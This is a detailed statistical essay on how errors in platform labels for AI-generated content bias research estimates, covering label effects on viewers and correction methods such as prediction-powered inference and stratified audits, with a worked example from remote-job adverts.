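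How much the scale error matters depends on how the researcher uses the estimate. The factor of 1.7 drops out if the study reports the effect of one standard deviation of exposure, because the labels compress everyone's exposure by the same factor. It also largely cancels out in a calculation that uses labelled shares throughout. The average labelled share is 6.9%, and 6.9% × 1.7 is 11.7% rather than the true 10%, so false positives make the total effect about 17% too large. The full error remains if someone multiplies the inflated effect by a corrected estimate of exposure, such as the true 10%, perhaps taken from another study.

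All this assumes that labels work equally well in every feed. In the September upload test, platforms labelled between 41% and 82% of the same team's files, so labelling rates depend on which apps people use. Detection rates also vary between groups of writers. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open detectors on texts that differed in dialect, age, topic and other respects, and found particularly low detection rates for text in the style of underrepresented groups.

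When detection rates vary between people, two people with the same exposure can get different labelled shares. This noise flattens the estimated relationship. We assume that the true AI share has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that detection rates average 60% but vary independently of exposure and beliefs.

| Standard deviation of detection rates between people | Estimated effect ÷ true effect |
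|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.7 |
| 10 points | 1.5 |
| 20 points | 1.1 |
| 30 points | 0.7 |

At 20 points the two errors nearly cancel, but a researcher couldn't tell this from the labels. Measuring each feed from a small sample of posts adds more noise. If the detection rate is 60% for everyone, the ratio is 0.7 when the researcher records 50 posts per person and 1.5 when they record 500. This noise can come from chance in which posts are recorded, so it would be there even with perfect labels.

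If labelling rates are related to beliefs, the estimated effect can be too high or too low. People who follow accounts that spread fabricated war footage may see few labels, because those creators avoid disclosure, and may also hold more false beliefs about the war. If so, people with more false beliefs would appear to have seen less AI content, which could hide a harmful effect or even make AI content look protective.

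### When AI status is the outcome

Some studies ask what leads people to use AI, so the label is the outcome. Suppose that a platform starts paying some of its creators, and 20% of the paid creators' posts are AI content, compared with 10% for the others. The labelled shares are 12.8% and 6.9%, and the difference is 5.9 points instead of 10. With error rates that are the same in both groups:

observed difference = (d − f) × true difference

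The same factor of 0.59 that inflated the estimated effect of exposure shrinks the estimate here. Unlike the attenuation factor for a comparison of AI and human posts, it doesn't depend on prevalence. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same kind of shrinkage in clinical trials that classify patients as responders or non-responders to a treatment.

If labelling error rates differ between two groups, the groups can appear to use AI at different rates when they don't. For example, paid creators and a comparison group might both use AI for 10% of their posts, with labels that wrongly flag 1% of each group's human-made posts. If the labels catch 60% of the paid creators' AI posts but only 40% of the comparison group's, the labelled shares are 6.9% and 4.9%, and paid creators seem to use AI about 40% more. This could easily happen if paid creators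 preferred tools that mark their output.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a false result of this kind using 448,000 comments from news sites, which human annotators had rated for toxicity. Google's Perspective classifier matched the annotators' ratings on 92% of comments, but it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. When the team used the classifier's labels to study what predicts toxicity, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. They found no detectable relationship when they used the annotators' ratings.

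## When the label itself changes what people do

Viewers can see labels and may react to them, although the calculations so far assume they don't. Someone who reads "AI info" under a video may trust it less or scroll past, and the platform may show labelled posts to fewer people. The label that a researcher uses to record a post's origin can therefore also affect the likes and shares the researcher is counting.

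### Three parts of one gap

Suppose a label on the invented platform cuts a post's sharing rate by 5 percentage points, whoever made the post. The labelled group's rate falls from 28.7% to 23.7% while the unlabelled group's stays at 20.4%, so the observed gap shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.3.

More generally, if AI origin has the same effect on every AI post:

observed gap = effect of the label + (a₁ − a₀) × effect of AI origin + difference in who labels what

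As before, a₁ and a₀ are the AI shares of the labelled and unlabelled groups. The effect of AI origin is how much being AI-made changes an unlabelled post's sharing rate. The last term is the gap that would remain if people had made every post and none had a label. On the platform, the sum is −5 + 0.83 × 10 + 0 = 3.3.

That last term is rarely zero on a real platform, partly because each platform's rules determine which posts get labels. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, OnlyFans and Pixabay require creators to disclose all AI content, while most platforms with a disclosure rule limit it to realistic content. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv base their disclosure rules on authorship. Labelled posts may therefore be mostly lifelike scenes on one site and mostly illustrations on another, and viewers might share these at different rates even if none were made with AI.

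Very different platforms can produce the same observed gap:

| Effect of the label | Effect of AI origin | Difference in who labels what | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 0 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

Correcting for labelling errors doesn't help. Dividing 3.3 by 0.83 gives 4.0, which is right only for the platform in the second row.

Even a researcher who knew which posts were AI-generated would not find the 10 points. With 60% of AI posts labelled, viewers share AI posts 27.0% of the time and human posts 19.95% of the time, a gap of about 7 points. That gap is the right figure for a platform that wants to know how AI posts perform under its current labelling. But if the platform labelled every AI post, the gap would fall to about 5 points without any change in the posts.

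### Likes, shares and reach

A platform can also reduce the distribution of labelled posts. Suppose that every post normally gets 1,000 viewers and that the label doesn't change how viewers react. Labelled posts then average 287 shares and unlabelled ones 204. If the ranking system showed labelled posts to only 700 people, they would average 201 shares, and the advantage of AI posts would disappear from a study that counts shares. Dividing by views restores the 28.7% share rate, provided that the 700 viewers resemble the original 1,000. If the ranking system kept showing labelled posts to a creator's followers but not to strangers, the rate would probably rise. Researchers outside a platform usually can't see whether its ranking system uses the label.

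Field data on likes therefore mix viewers' reactions with the platform's decisions. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) examined TikTok engagement after the company introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement in both. *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, in the newsletter Science Says, reports a 7% to 8% drop in likes and a TikTok dataset of 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. The experiments had no ranking system that could demote a post, so viewers' reactions alone can reduce engagement. A 7% to 8% drop in likes on the invented platform would leave an observed gap of about 6 points, so the example's 5-point label effect is on the high side.

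Carney and colleagues trace the drop to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that viewers feel with a creator. Viewers think that a creator who used AI put in less effort. If they are right about the cause, creators who depend most on that bond lose the most by disclosing AI use and have the strongest reason not to. Labels would then appear mostly on posts where they do little harm, and a study of those posts would underestimate the effect of compulsory labelling.

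Other experiments have found different effects on engagement. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, researchers at Copenhagen Business School found that labelling identical content as AI-generated reduced engagement, and that an "AI-enhanced" label reduced it less. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 participants. The labels made people believe that content was AI-generated but did not reduce engagement.

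A label's effect also depends on the outcome measured. A field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, found that disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced link clicks and three-second video plays. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports an experiment on summaries of customer reviews, with about 22,000 people in each group. An AI label increased engagement early in the buying process but reduced purchases. Purchases were rare, around a hundred or fewer in most groups, so the effect on purchases is less certain than the sample size suggests.

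### What labels do to belief

The best evidence on how labels affect perceived accuracy comes from a random sample of the British public. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. They rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the other readers did. They were also less interested in the policy, but supported it just as much and were no more worried about misinformation online.

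The team ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the people it asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label reduced perceived accuracy less among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of the technology, so the effect may have shrunk as people became familiar with AI.

A label's wording changes how much it reduces belief in a post's claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images that had circulated online. In the first, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced it by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. Pooling data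 from platforms with different notices, or from before and after a platform rewords its notice, therefore mixes different label effects.

Because every image in those experiments was misleading, the data can't show whether a label makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,354 people in the US and the EU in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Each person judged 24 simulated posts, six for each combination of image source (AI or human-made) and claim (true or false). One group saw no labels, one saw labels on all the AI images, and one saw wrong or missing labels on a third of all the images.

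Labels slightly improved how often participants correctly rejected false claims illustrated by AI images, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also made participants less willing to believe true claims with AI images. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as a sign that the caption was false. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without.

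People can doubt a text's accuracy and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read AI-written policy messages that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a person, or unlabeled. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive, which fits the unchanged policy support in the British experiment.

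The direction of the effect also varies. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire* describes a study in which AI labels made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less credible, the opposite of the result for false claims with AI images. To subtract a label effect from a feed, a researcher needs an estimate for the same kind of content and the same outcome.

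### Whether unlabelled posts gain credibility

If viewers think a platform labels AI content, they may take a missing label as evidence that a picture is real. Psychologists found a similar effect, which they called the implied truth effect, in which headlines without a fact-checking warning became more believable when other headlines had one.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images had a label. The labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.031).

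Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that participants in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, typically real photographs used out of context. They were no more likely to believe true claims with human-made images, though a missing label should make those more credible too. The team had told both groups that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated, which may have encouraged them to draw conclusions from a missing label.

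An experiment on news headlines by Altay and Gilardi, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found no such spillover. The effect may be specific to pictures, which people treat as proof that something happened. It is also unclear whether unlabelled fakes benefit. In the German data, the gain was 0.024 for genuine photographs and a statistically non-significant 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the sample was too small to show whether the two gains differ. Labels could plausibly give unlabelled images in general a small gain, but these experiments don't establish that labels make the remaining AI fakes much more convincing.

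Even a small gain for unlabelled posts distorts a comparison between labelled and unlabelled posts. If the gain is a fifth of the label's direct effect, as in the German experiment, then labels that cut sharing by 5 points would raise the sharing of unlabelled posts by 1 point. On the invented platform, the sharing rate of unlabelled posts would be 21.4% and the observed gap would fall to 2.3 points. The unlabelled posts would be a contaminated comparison group, because their sharing rate would differ from the rate on a platform without labels.

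### People who only seem unexposed

Studies that compare people who have seen a labelled deepfake with people who haven't face a related problem, because the second group may include people who saw only unlabelled ones. Only a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with risk words had a label. At that rate, about 30% of people who saw three such deepfakes would see no label on any of them, and a study that treated the second group as unexposed would misclassify them.

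New users also can't serve as an unexposed comparison group. In *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, Constantin (2026) reports that the video software company Kapwing classed 59% of the videos shown to new TikTok accounts as AI-generated junk. Kapwing's definition may be broader than a researcher's, but even a much lower share would mean that new users are exposed.

Asking people what they have seen doesn't solve this. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tend to assume that humans made the works they like, whatever the source. Someone who enjoyed a feed full of AI pictures might sincerely report having seen hardly any.

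Chao, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023) studied such mistakes in trials where participants pass on health advice to people they know. In *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized trials*, they show that if researchers assign 20% of these contacts to the wrong network, the estimated difference in risk is 20% too small. This is attenuation again, and the result assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome.

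With AI labels, that condition fails whenever labels affect viewers, because a missing label both hides the exposure and removes the warning. Suppose that 20% of people believe a false claim about a war if they have seen no fabricated footage, 25% if they have seen it with a label and 31% if they have seen it without one. If 40% of the people recorded as unexposed have in fact seen unlabelled footage, 24.4% of the whole group believe the claim. Comparing this group with people who saw labelled footage shows a difference of 0.6 points, although the footage raised belief by 5 points with a label and 11 points without one.

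### Crossing origin with the label

An experiment can separate these parts by taking items of known origin and deciding at random which ones carry a label. On the invented platform, the result would look like this:

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AI content | 30% | 25% |
| Human-made | 20% | 15% |

The difference between the rows is the effect of AI origin, 10 points, and the difference between the columns is the effect of the label, −5 points. Many experiments fill only part of the table. Wittenberg and colleagues used only AI images, so they could measure the effect of the label but not of origin. Comparing labelled AI posts with unlabelled human ones gives 5 points, which mixes the two effects. With all four cells, researchers can also test whether a label harms AI posts more than human ones.

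Assigning labels at random removes the difference in who labels what, but it doesn't make the AI and human posts comparable. To make them more comparable, researchers could give the same brief to human writers and to a model. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not interpret the difference between AI and human-made images in their study because they had not controlled for other differences between the posts.

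Varying the label's message also helps separate the effect of adding any label from the effect of mentioning AI, which an experiment with only an AI label would mix. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces labeled "Made with AI", labeled "Made by a human" or unlabeled. The brain responses they measured did not differ between AI and real faces. Both labels drew early attention, and wrong labels prompted a later response associated with re-evaluating an image.

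Finally, some participants should see no labels at all, so that researchers have a baseline unaffected by labelling. If researchers randomise labels only within each person's feed, the unlabelled posts may gain credibility. If they gain 1 point, a label effect of −5 points looks like −6.

### From the experiment to the feed

Participants in such experiments often pay more attention than ordinary viewers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, which few people consider while scrolling. Even in an experiment, readers can miss a label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German study in which an AI label on a nutrition text hardly changed its ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled version reported that it had mentioned a source.

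The share of posts with labels also differed, from a quarter in the German Instagram experiment's two label groups to 6.9% on the invented platform, and the credibility gained by unlabelled posts may depend on how often people see labels. Experiments with mock posts also have no ranking system, so they leave out the effects of demotion. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) contrasts mock feeds with experiments on live platforms, where researchers can post or buy advertisements like any other user but can't control the underlying system. Viewers behave more naturally on live platforms, but the platform may decide which people see which version.

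A crossed experiment can't show who labels what in a real feed, because the researchers assign the labels themselves. They can only infer it from the difference between the gap the experiment predicts and the gap on the platform. Suppose an experiment gives a label effect of −5 and an origin effect of 10, and the platform shows a gap of 1 point instead of the expected 3.3. The 2.3-point difference could arise because creators label posts that would have done worse anyway, because the platform demotes labelled posts, or because people in the experiment reacted differently from people scrolling at home.

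## Correcting an effect estimate with error rates or a checked subsample

On the invented platform, the labels give a gap in sharing between AI and human-made posts of 8.3 points when the true gap is 10 (assuming again that viewers ignore the labels). Researchers can try to correct the estimate with label error rates measured elsewhere, such as in an upload test, or by establishing the true status of a sample of their own posts. Borrowed error rates take less work, but that correction fails if the labels tend to miss the AI posts that are shared most.

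### Working backwards from error rates

Random labelling errors multiply the true gap by a₁ − a₀, the difference between the AI shares of the labelled and unlabelled groups. Dividing by the same number undoes this:

true gap = observed gap / (a₁ − a₀)

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the prevalence p from the labelled share q, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Then:

a₁ − a₀ = p(1 − p)(d − f) / [q(1 − q)]

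On the platform, this factor is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.59 / (0.069 × 0.931) = 0.827, so the corrected estimate is 8.27 / 0.827 = 10. Dividing the ends of the interval by the same factor changes it from 7.8–8.8 to 9.4–10.6.

Simulation-extrapolation also corrects the estimate but doesn't need a formula for the bias, which helps when a study has many control variables and nobody has derived one. The researcher adds more errors to the labels and measures how the estimate changes. On the platform, the researcher applies the same errors again, so that 40% of the labelled posts lose their label at random and 1% of the unlabelled ones gain one. The gap falls from 8.3 to 6.5 points, and another round brings it down to 4.8. A smooth curve through these three estimates, which lie almost on a straight line, gives a gap of 10.1 points when extended back to labels with no errors.

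This method works less well when AI content is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the three gaps are 3.7, 1.8 and 1.0 points, and the same kind of curve gives 6.7 instead of 10 because the true curve rises steeply where there are no data. TeBlunthuis and colleagues mention the method only in passing, because they see no advantage in it once a researcher has hand-checked items.

Battaglia and colleagues derived a correction for regressions that needs only a false-positive rate. They define this as the share of all items that the classifier wrongly flags, so on the platform it is 900 out of 100,000, or 0.9%, and not 1%. Call it F. In a regression with no control variables the correction is:

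corrected gap = observed gap × (1 + F / [q(1 − q)])

This gives 8.27 × 1.14 = 9.4 points. The result is below 10 partly because the formula leaves out the number of misses, assuming that the classifier makes as many misses as false positives. The platform's labels have 4,000 misses and 900 false positives. A more general version in Christensen and colleagues has a separate term for misses and gives 9.7. The remaining 0.3-point gap arises because both formulas are approximations for small errors.

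In a simulation by Battaglia and colleagues, a classifier misclassified about 1.2% of 25,000 items, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 5% of the time. After they corrected the estimates with a false-positive rate measured on 1,000 checked items, the intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time.

### The 2026 bootstrap

Christensen and colleagues make a similar correction by simulation, using a bootstrap, which creates many artificial datasets from the real one. In each artificial dataset, every item has a "true" status and a label, and the two disagree as often as they did in a checked sample. The outcomes depend on the "true" status, but the regression uses the label. Since the researcher knows which effect went into these datasets, the average shortfall in the estimates shows how much labeling errors reduce the estimated effect. The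 researcher then adds that amount to the estimate from the real data.

The recommended version draws the true AI status and the label together for each artificial dataset. It also redraws the error rates each time, because they come from a small sample and are uncertain, and it includes an adjustment for rare categories. A simpler version treats the existing labels as the truth and adds errors to them, but it gives wrong results when AI status is related to other variables in the regression, such as topic.

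In simulations with 8,000 items, half of them positive, and a total error rate of about 1%, ordinary 95% intervals contained the truth 15.5% of the time. The shortcut raised this to 73.2% and the recommended bootstrap to 94.5%. In a setting closer to AI content on social media, with 5% of items positive and error rates three times as high, the recommended bootstrap's intervals contained the truth only 79.4% of the time, and the formula's intervals 84.6%.

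Both teams applied their methods to 16,315 adverts for hotel and restaurant jobs in San Diego, 2.4% of which a classifier had marked as remote. Before correction, the jobs marked remote paid 0.649 log points more, or nearly twice as much. (A log point is a difference in the logarithm of pay. Small ones are close to percentages, so 0.05 is about 5%.) Christensen and colleagues' corrected estimate is 0.90, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.06. A version of Battaglia and colleagues' paper that Farahat quotes gives 1.05 from the same error rate. The first estimate matches multiplying 0.649 by 1 + 0.384, and the second matches dividing it by 1 − 0.384. The two calculations would give similar results if errors were rare, but 9 of the 26 flagged adverts that the team read were not remote.

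Nobody read the other 974 adverts in that check, so the number of remote jobs the classifier missed is unknown. Christensen and colleagues assumed there were as many misses as false positives, and doubling the assumed number of misses barely changed the result.

### What these corrections assume

Borrowed error rates have to fit the new data. The table shows how the platform's 8.3-point estimate changes when a researcher corrects it with rates that don't fit.

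| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected gap (true gap: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 8.7 |
| 60% | 1% | 10.0 |
| 60% | 2% | 11.8 |
| 60% | 5% | 28.9 |
| 33% | 1% | 11.0 |

Overstating the false-positive rate distorts the corrected estimate most, because the researcher then believes that most labelled posts are human-made and scales up the gap between labelled and unlabelled posts too much. No audit of platform labels has measured that rate properly. Detection rates also don't transfer well from one kind of content to another, since platforms labelled 61% of test uploads but only 33% of deepfakes.

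All these methods also assume that the labels miss popular and unpopular AI posts equally often. Suppose viewers share correctly labeled AI posts 28% of the time and missed ones 33% of the time. The observed gap is then 6.4 points, and dividing by 0.827 raises it to 7.7. If viewers share missed posts so much more often that the observed gap is −5.7 points, the same correction gives −6.9, which is further from the truth.

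Christensen and colleagues allow errors to be related to outcomes, but only if the relationship is small compared with the sampling error. Even a researcher who knew both error rates exactly couldn't detect a larger relationship without also knowing how the missed posts performed.

### Checking a sample of posts

To find that out, the researcher needs posts whose true status and sharing rate are both known. The simplest approach would be to analyse only those posts and ignore the labels. With 2,000 posts drawn at random, about 200 of them AI content, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 7.1 to 12.9 points, assuming as before that sharing rates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

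Two methods get more out of the same checking work by also using the labels on all the other posts. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* proposed design-based supervised learning the same year. Both use the same core estimator, which starts with the result from the labels and adds the difference between truth and label measured in the checked posts.

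Let A be a post's true status and L its label, both 1 for AI and 0 for human-made. Y is the number of times viewers shared the post, and π is the probability that the researcher would pick it for checking. The sums run over the checked posts:

AI posts = labelled posts + Σ (A − L) / π

shares of AI posts = shares of labelled posts + Σ Y(A − L) / π

A − L is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correctly labelled post, so only labelling errors change the estimate. Dividing by π makes each checked post also represent unchecked posts. If a researcher checks 1 in 62 unlabelled posts, each miss found counts as 62 misses.

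Suppose each post on the platform has 1,000 viewers. If the checked sample is perfectly representative, the calculation looks like this:

| | Posts | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI | 6,900 | 1,980,000 |
| Subtract the false positives | 900 | 180,000 |
| Add the misses | 4,000 | 1,200,000 |
| AI content | 10,000 | 3,000,000 |

The AI posts have a sharing rate of 30%. All posts on the platform received 21 million shares, so the other 90,000 posts received 18 million. Their sharing rate is 20%, which is 10 percentage points lower.

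The method tolerates selective errors because it uses the missed posts' own shares. In the case above, where viewers share caught posts 28% of the time and missed ones 33%, the labelled posts have 1,860,000 shares. Subtracting 180,000 and adding 1,320,000 for the misses gives 3,000,000 again. The correction works regardless of why the labels missed those posts or how much more often viewers shared them.

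### Why the probabilities must be known

The researcher must know π, the probability that a post is checked, for every checked post, and π can't be zero for any post in the study. Random selection guarantees this. Fakes exposed by journalists and posts reported by users don't qualify, even if carefully verified, because nobody knows how likely each post was to be noticed. Popular fakes are surely more likely to be noticed, so the correction would treat their sharing rates as typical of all the fakes the labels missed. Posts that are awkward to check can't be left out either. If the researcher never checks posts under 50 words, the labels' errors on those posts stay in the estimate.

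Posts don't all need the same probability of being checked. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for checked samples that are weighted, stratified or clustered. Clustering matters for AI content because it may be easier to check all the posts of 100 creators than one post each from several thousand. But posts by the same creator resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of posts from different people.

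Design-based supervised learning applies more narrowly than the table above, to studies in which the label is the outcome, such as a study of whether paying creators leads them to use more AI. In its simplest form, every unchecked post keeps its label of 0 or 1, and every checked post gets L + (A − L) / π. With π at 1 in 50, a checked miss gets the value 50 and a checked false positive gets −49. These values make no sense for single posts, but their average over many posts is right, and the researcher can use them in an ordinary regression. In tests on 18 classification tasks, the method had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It needs the full collection of posts from the start, so it doesn't directly cover a feed that keeps growing.

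Other methods use checked items but replace the known probabilities with a statistical model of the errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four such methods on simulated data, using classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate.

| Method | AI status as the cause, random errors | AI status as the cause, selective errors | AI status as the outcome, random errors | AI status as the outcome, selective errors |
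|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Multiple imputation | works | works | works | fails |
| Pseudo-likelihood | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | works | works | works | works |

Regression calibration predicts the true status from the label and uses the prediction in the regression, which assumes that the label's errors are unrelated to the outcome. Multiple imputation fills in the true status of unchecked items several times and can use the outcome to do so. The pseudo-likelihood method relies on summary error rates, with the weaknesses described above. The team's own method, the only one that worked in every case, models the errors jointly with the relationship under study, so it depends on the researcher choosing the right model for both. A correction based on known sampling probabilities does not need an error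 model.

### Which posts to check

Suppose the researcher on the platform can check 2,000 posts and randomly samples 500 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled ones. The 500 labelled posts contain about 65 false positives. The 1,500 unlabelled posts contain only about 64 misses, because AI content makes up 4.3% of unlabelled posts, and by chance there might be only 50. The corrected interval runs from about 7.7 to 12.3, which is hardly better than the interval the researcher would get by ignoring the labels.

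The checked subsample needs to include unlabelled posts, because that is where the missed AI posts are. Errors are easy to find among the labelled posts, but checking those alone would only show that 87% of the labels are right. If the missed posts do 5 points better than the caught ones, removing every false positive would still leave the gap at 7.4.

A detector can make that search more efficient. If it flags 78% of the 4,000 missed AI posts and 1% of the 89,100 unlabelled human ones, it splits the unlabelled posts into a small group that is mostly AI content and a large group with very little. The researcher can then sample the two groups at different rates.

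| Group | Posts | Checked | Label errors found | Posts each checked post stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 6,900 | 350 | 46 | 20 |
| Unlabelled, detector flags it | 4,011 | 500 | 389 | 8 |
| Unlabelled, detector doesn't flag it | 89,089 | 1,150 | 11 | 77 |

The interval narrows to about 8.5 to 11.5. The simpler design would need about 4,600 checks to get an interval that narrow. As with Pinterest's risk scores, a worse detector would widen the interval but wouldn't bias the estimate.

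More than half of the checks go to the group with the fewest errors because 880 of its 89,089 posts are AI posts. These could affect the estimate a lot if they were all humanized posts by a few very successful accounts. The 11 AI posts found by checking this group represent all 880, and they account for about 60% of the remaining sampling variance.

The numbers of checks follow from a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which gives each group checks in proportion to its size times the spread of its errors. Write W for a group's share of all posts and S for the standard deviation of what its checked posts contribute to the correction, which is zero for a post with the right label. The number of checks needed for a target standard error is then:

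checks = (Σ W × S)² / (target standard error)²

On the platform, S is about 87 points for labelled posts, 196 for flagged ones and 22 for the rest, so Σ W × S is 33.6. A standard error of 1 point takes about 1,100 checks, and a standard error of half a point takes 4,500. Collecting more posts doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, which is the same for a platform with 100,000 posts as for one with 100 million in the same proportions.

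S isn't known in advance, so Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 items spread over all the groups, then a larger round aimed at the groups where errors matter most. If the pilot finds no errors among a group's n items, that group's S should not be set to zero, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Farahat uses that error rate in the calculation.

### A worked case from job adverts

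Farahat's November 2026 study is about remote work, but it has the same structure as a study of AI labels. It uses 35,618 US job adverts on LinkedIn with an annual salary. A small language model, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, read each advert's title and description and labelled the job as fully remote or not. Farahat could compare these labels with what employers had entered in the site's own field for this.

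According to the employers' field, 4,787 jobs (13.4%) were remote, and the model missed 2,637 of them (55%). It rarely flagged other jobs as remote by mistake. In the audit described below, about half of the missed adverts did not state where people would work, and only about a quarter stated that the job was remote. The adverts in that quarter tended to be long and to mention remote work once, in the middle or near the end, while the model easily caught short adverts that opened with it. Long adverts tend to be for better-paid jobs. Among similar adverts, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught.

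Farahat then changed the labels in several ways to see which errors caused the bias.

| How remote status was decided | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Language model's labels | 0.086 |
| The same without the false positives | 0.077 |
| The same without the misses | 0.153 |
| The same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |
| Employers' field | 0.150 |

Removing the misses removes the bias. Keeping the same number of misses but choosing them at random removes about two thirds of it, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

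The audit covered 650 adverts, with flagged and unflagged adverts drawn from each of ten groups of similar jobs. Two readers, Farahat and Anthropic's model Claude, judged each advert separately, with pay amounts masked and the label hidden, and had to quote the phrase that decided each case. They agreed on only 67% to 73% of the adverts, mostly because they applied "remote" differently to hybrid jobs, field jobs and jobs with an option to work from home. A written rule settled the disagreements.

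Blind reading matters because someone who sees a high salary may be more inclined to call a job remote. Farahat read the first 200 adverts with the salary visible, then reread them without it. The relationship between pay and remote verdicts was about three times as steep when the salary was visible. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference, and Claude's verdicts didn't show it. The equivalent for AI content would be to hide likes, shares and comments from the people who check the posts, since they may otherwise examine a viral video more closely than one few people watched.

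For the adverts that didn't say where people would work, Farahat calculated the estimate twice, once using the employers' field and once treating the jobs as not remote. The two estimates of the pay gap were 0.136 and 0.138. The corrected figure is that remote jobs paid about 15% more, whereas the labels alone suggested about 9%.

The correction moved the estimate most of the way to the employers' 0.150. But its interval of 0.075 to 0.191 still contains the uncorrected 0.086, so 650 checked adverts were not enough on their own to show that the labels were biased. The comparison with the employers' field makes the case convincing, and few studies of AI content have anything like it. Farahat estimates that a researcher would need 2,100 to 3,000 checked adverts with this label to reach a standard error of 0.03.

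A better label would reduce that to about 1,500. Farahat made one by adding a rule that counts an advert as remote if its location is just "United States". This raised the share of remote jobs caught from 45% to 72% and the uncorrected estimate from 0.086 to 0.124. In simulated audits that used the original label and did not specially target the checks, the combined estimate was no more precise than the estimate from the checked adverts alone. The labels improved precision only when they were better or when they guided the choice of which adverts to read. A researcher studying posts might also benefit from adding captions and hashtags to the platforms' labels before checking any posts.

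### What can count as truth about AI origin

A careful reader can often find out from a job advert whether the job is remote, but a post rarely discloses whether AI made it. The estimator requires a verdict on every sampled post, including the human-made ones, and each available source of evidence is more reliable for some verdicts than for others.

Companies that run models on their own servers can log their models' outputs. With access to these logs, a researcher could match a sampled post to the session that generated it, even if the file has lost every mark. This would need the company's cooperation and a way to protect its users' privacy. A match is strong evidence of AI involvement, but a missing match is only weak evidence that a human made the post, as with a watermark check. If one company's models had produced half of the platform's 4,000 missed AI posts, an audit that used only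 its logs and counted every unmatched post as human-made would find 2,000 of them.

Writing-process records are better at confirming human work. A document's edit history shows whether the text grew sentence by sentence, with false starts and corrections, or arrived in a single paste. For pictures, a camera's original file or a drawing program's layers can serve the same purpose. Such records exist for very few posts, so researchers would have to recruit creators and record them from then on. People might use AI less while being recorded, and a person can retype a chatbot's answer.

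Trained readers are the usual choice because they can judge any post, but they are also the most likely to repeat the errors in the labels. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit, for instance, coders called something AI only if they saw clear signs of it. If convincing fakes are the ones that platforms fail to label, viewers share most and coders accept as real, the check will miss the selective errors it was meant to measure. Readers do better when they can use evidence beyond the post, such as the original photograph behind an edited one.

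A researcher can ask the people who made the sampled posts to sign a statement about how they made them, ideally with some consequence for a false one. This is the most direct way to learn how much of the work AI did, which matters when the study's cut-off separates posts that AI lightly polished from posts that AI wrote. People who make deceptive posts are the least likely to reply or tell the truth, so statements would work better for company announcements on LinkedIn than for fabricated war footage.

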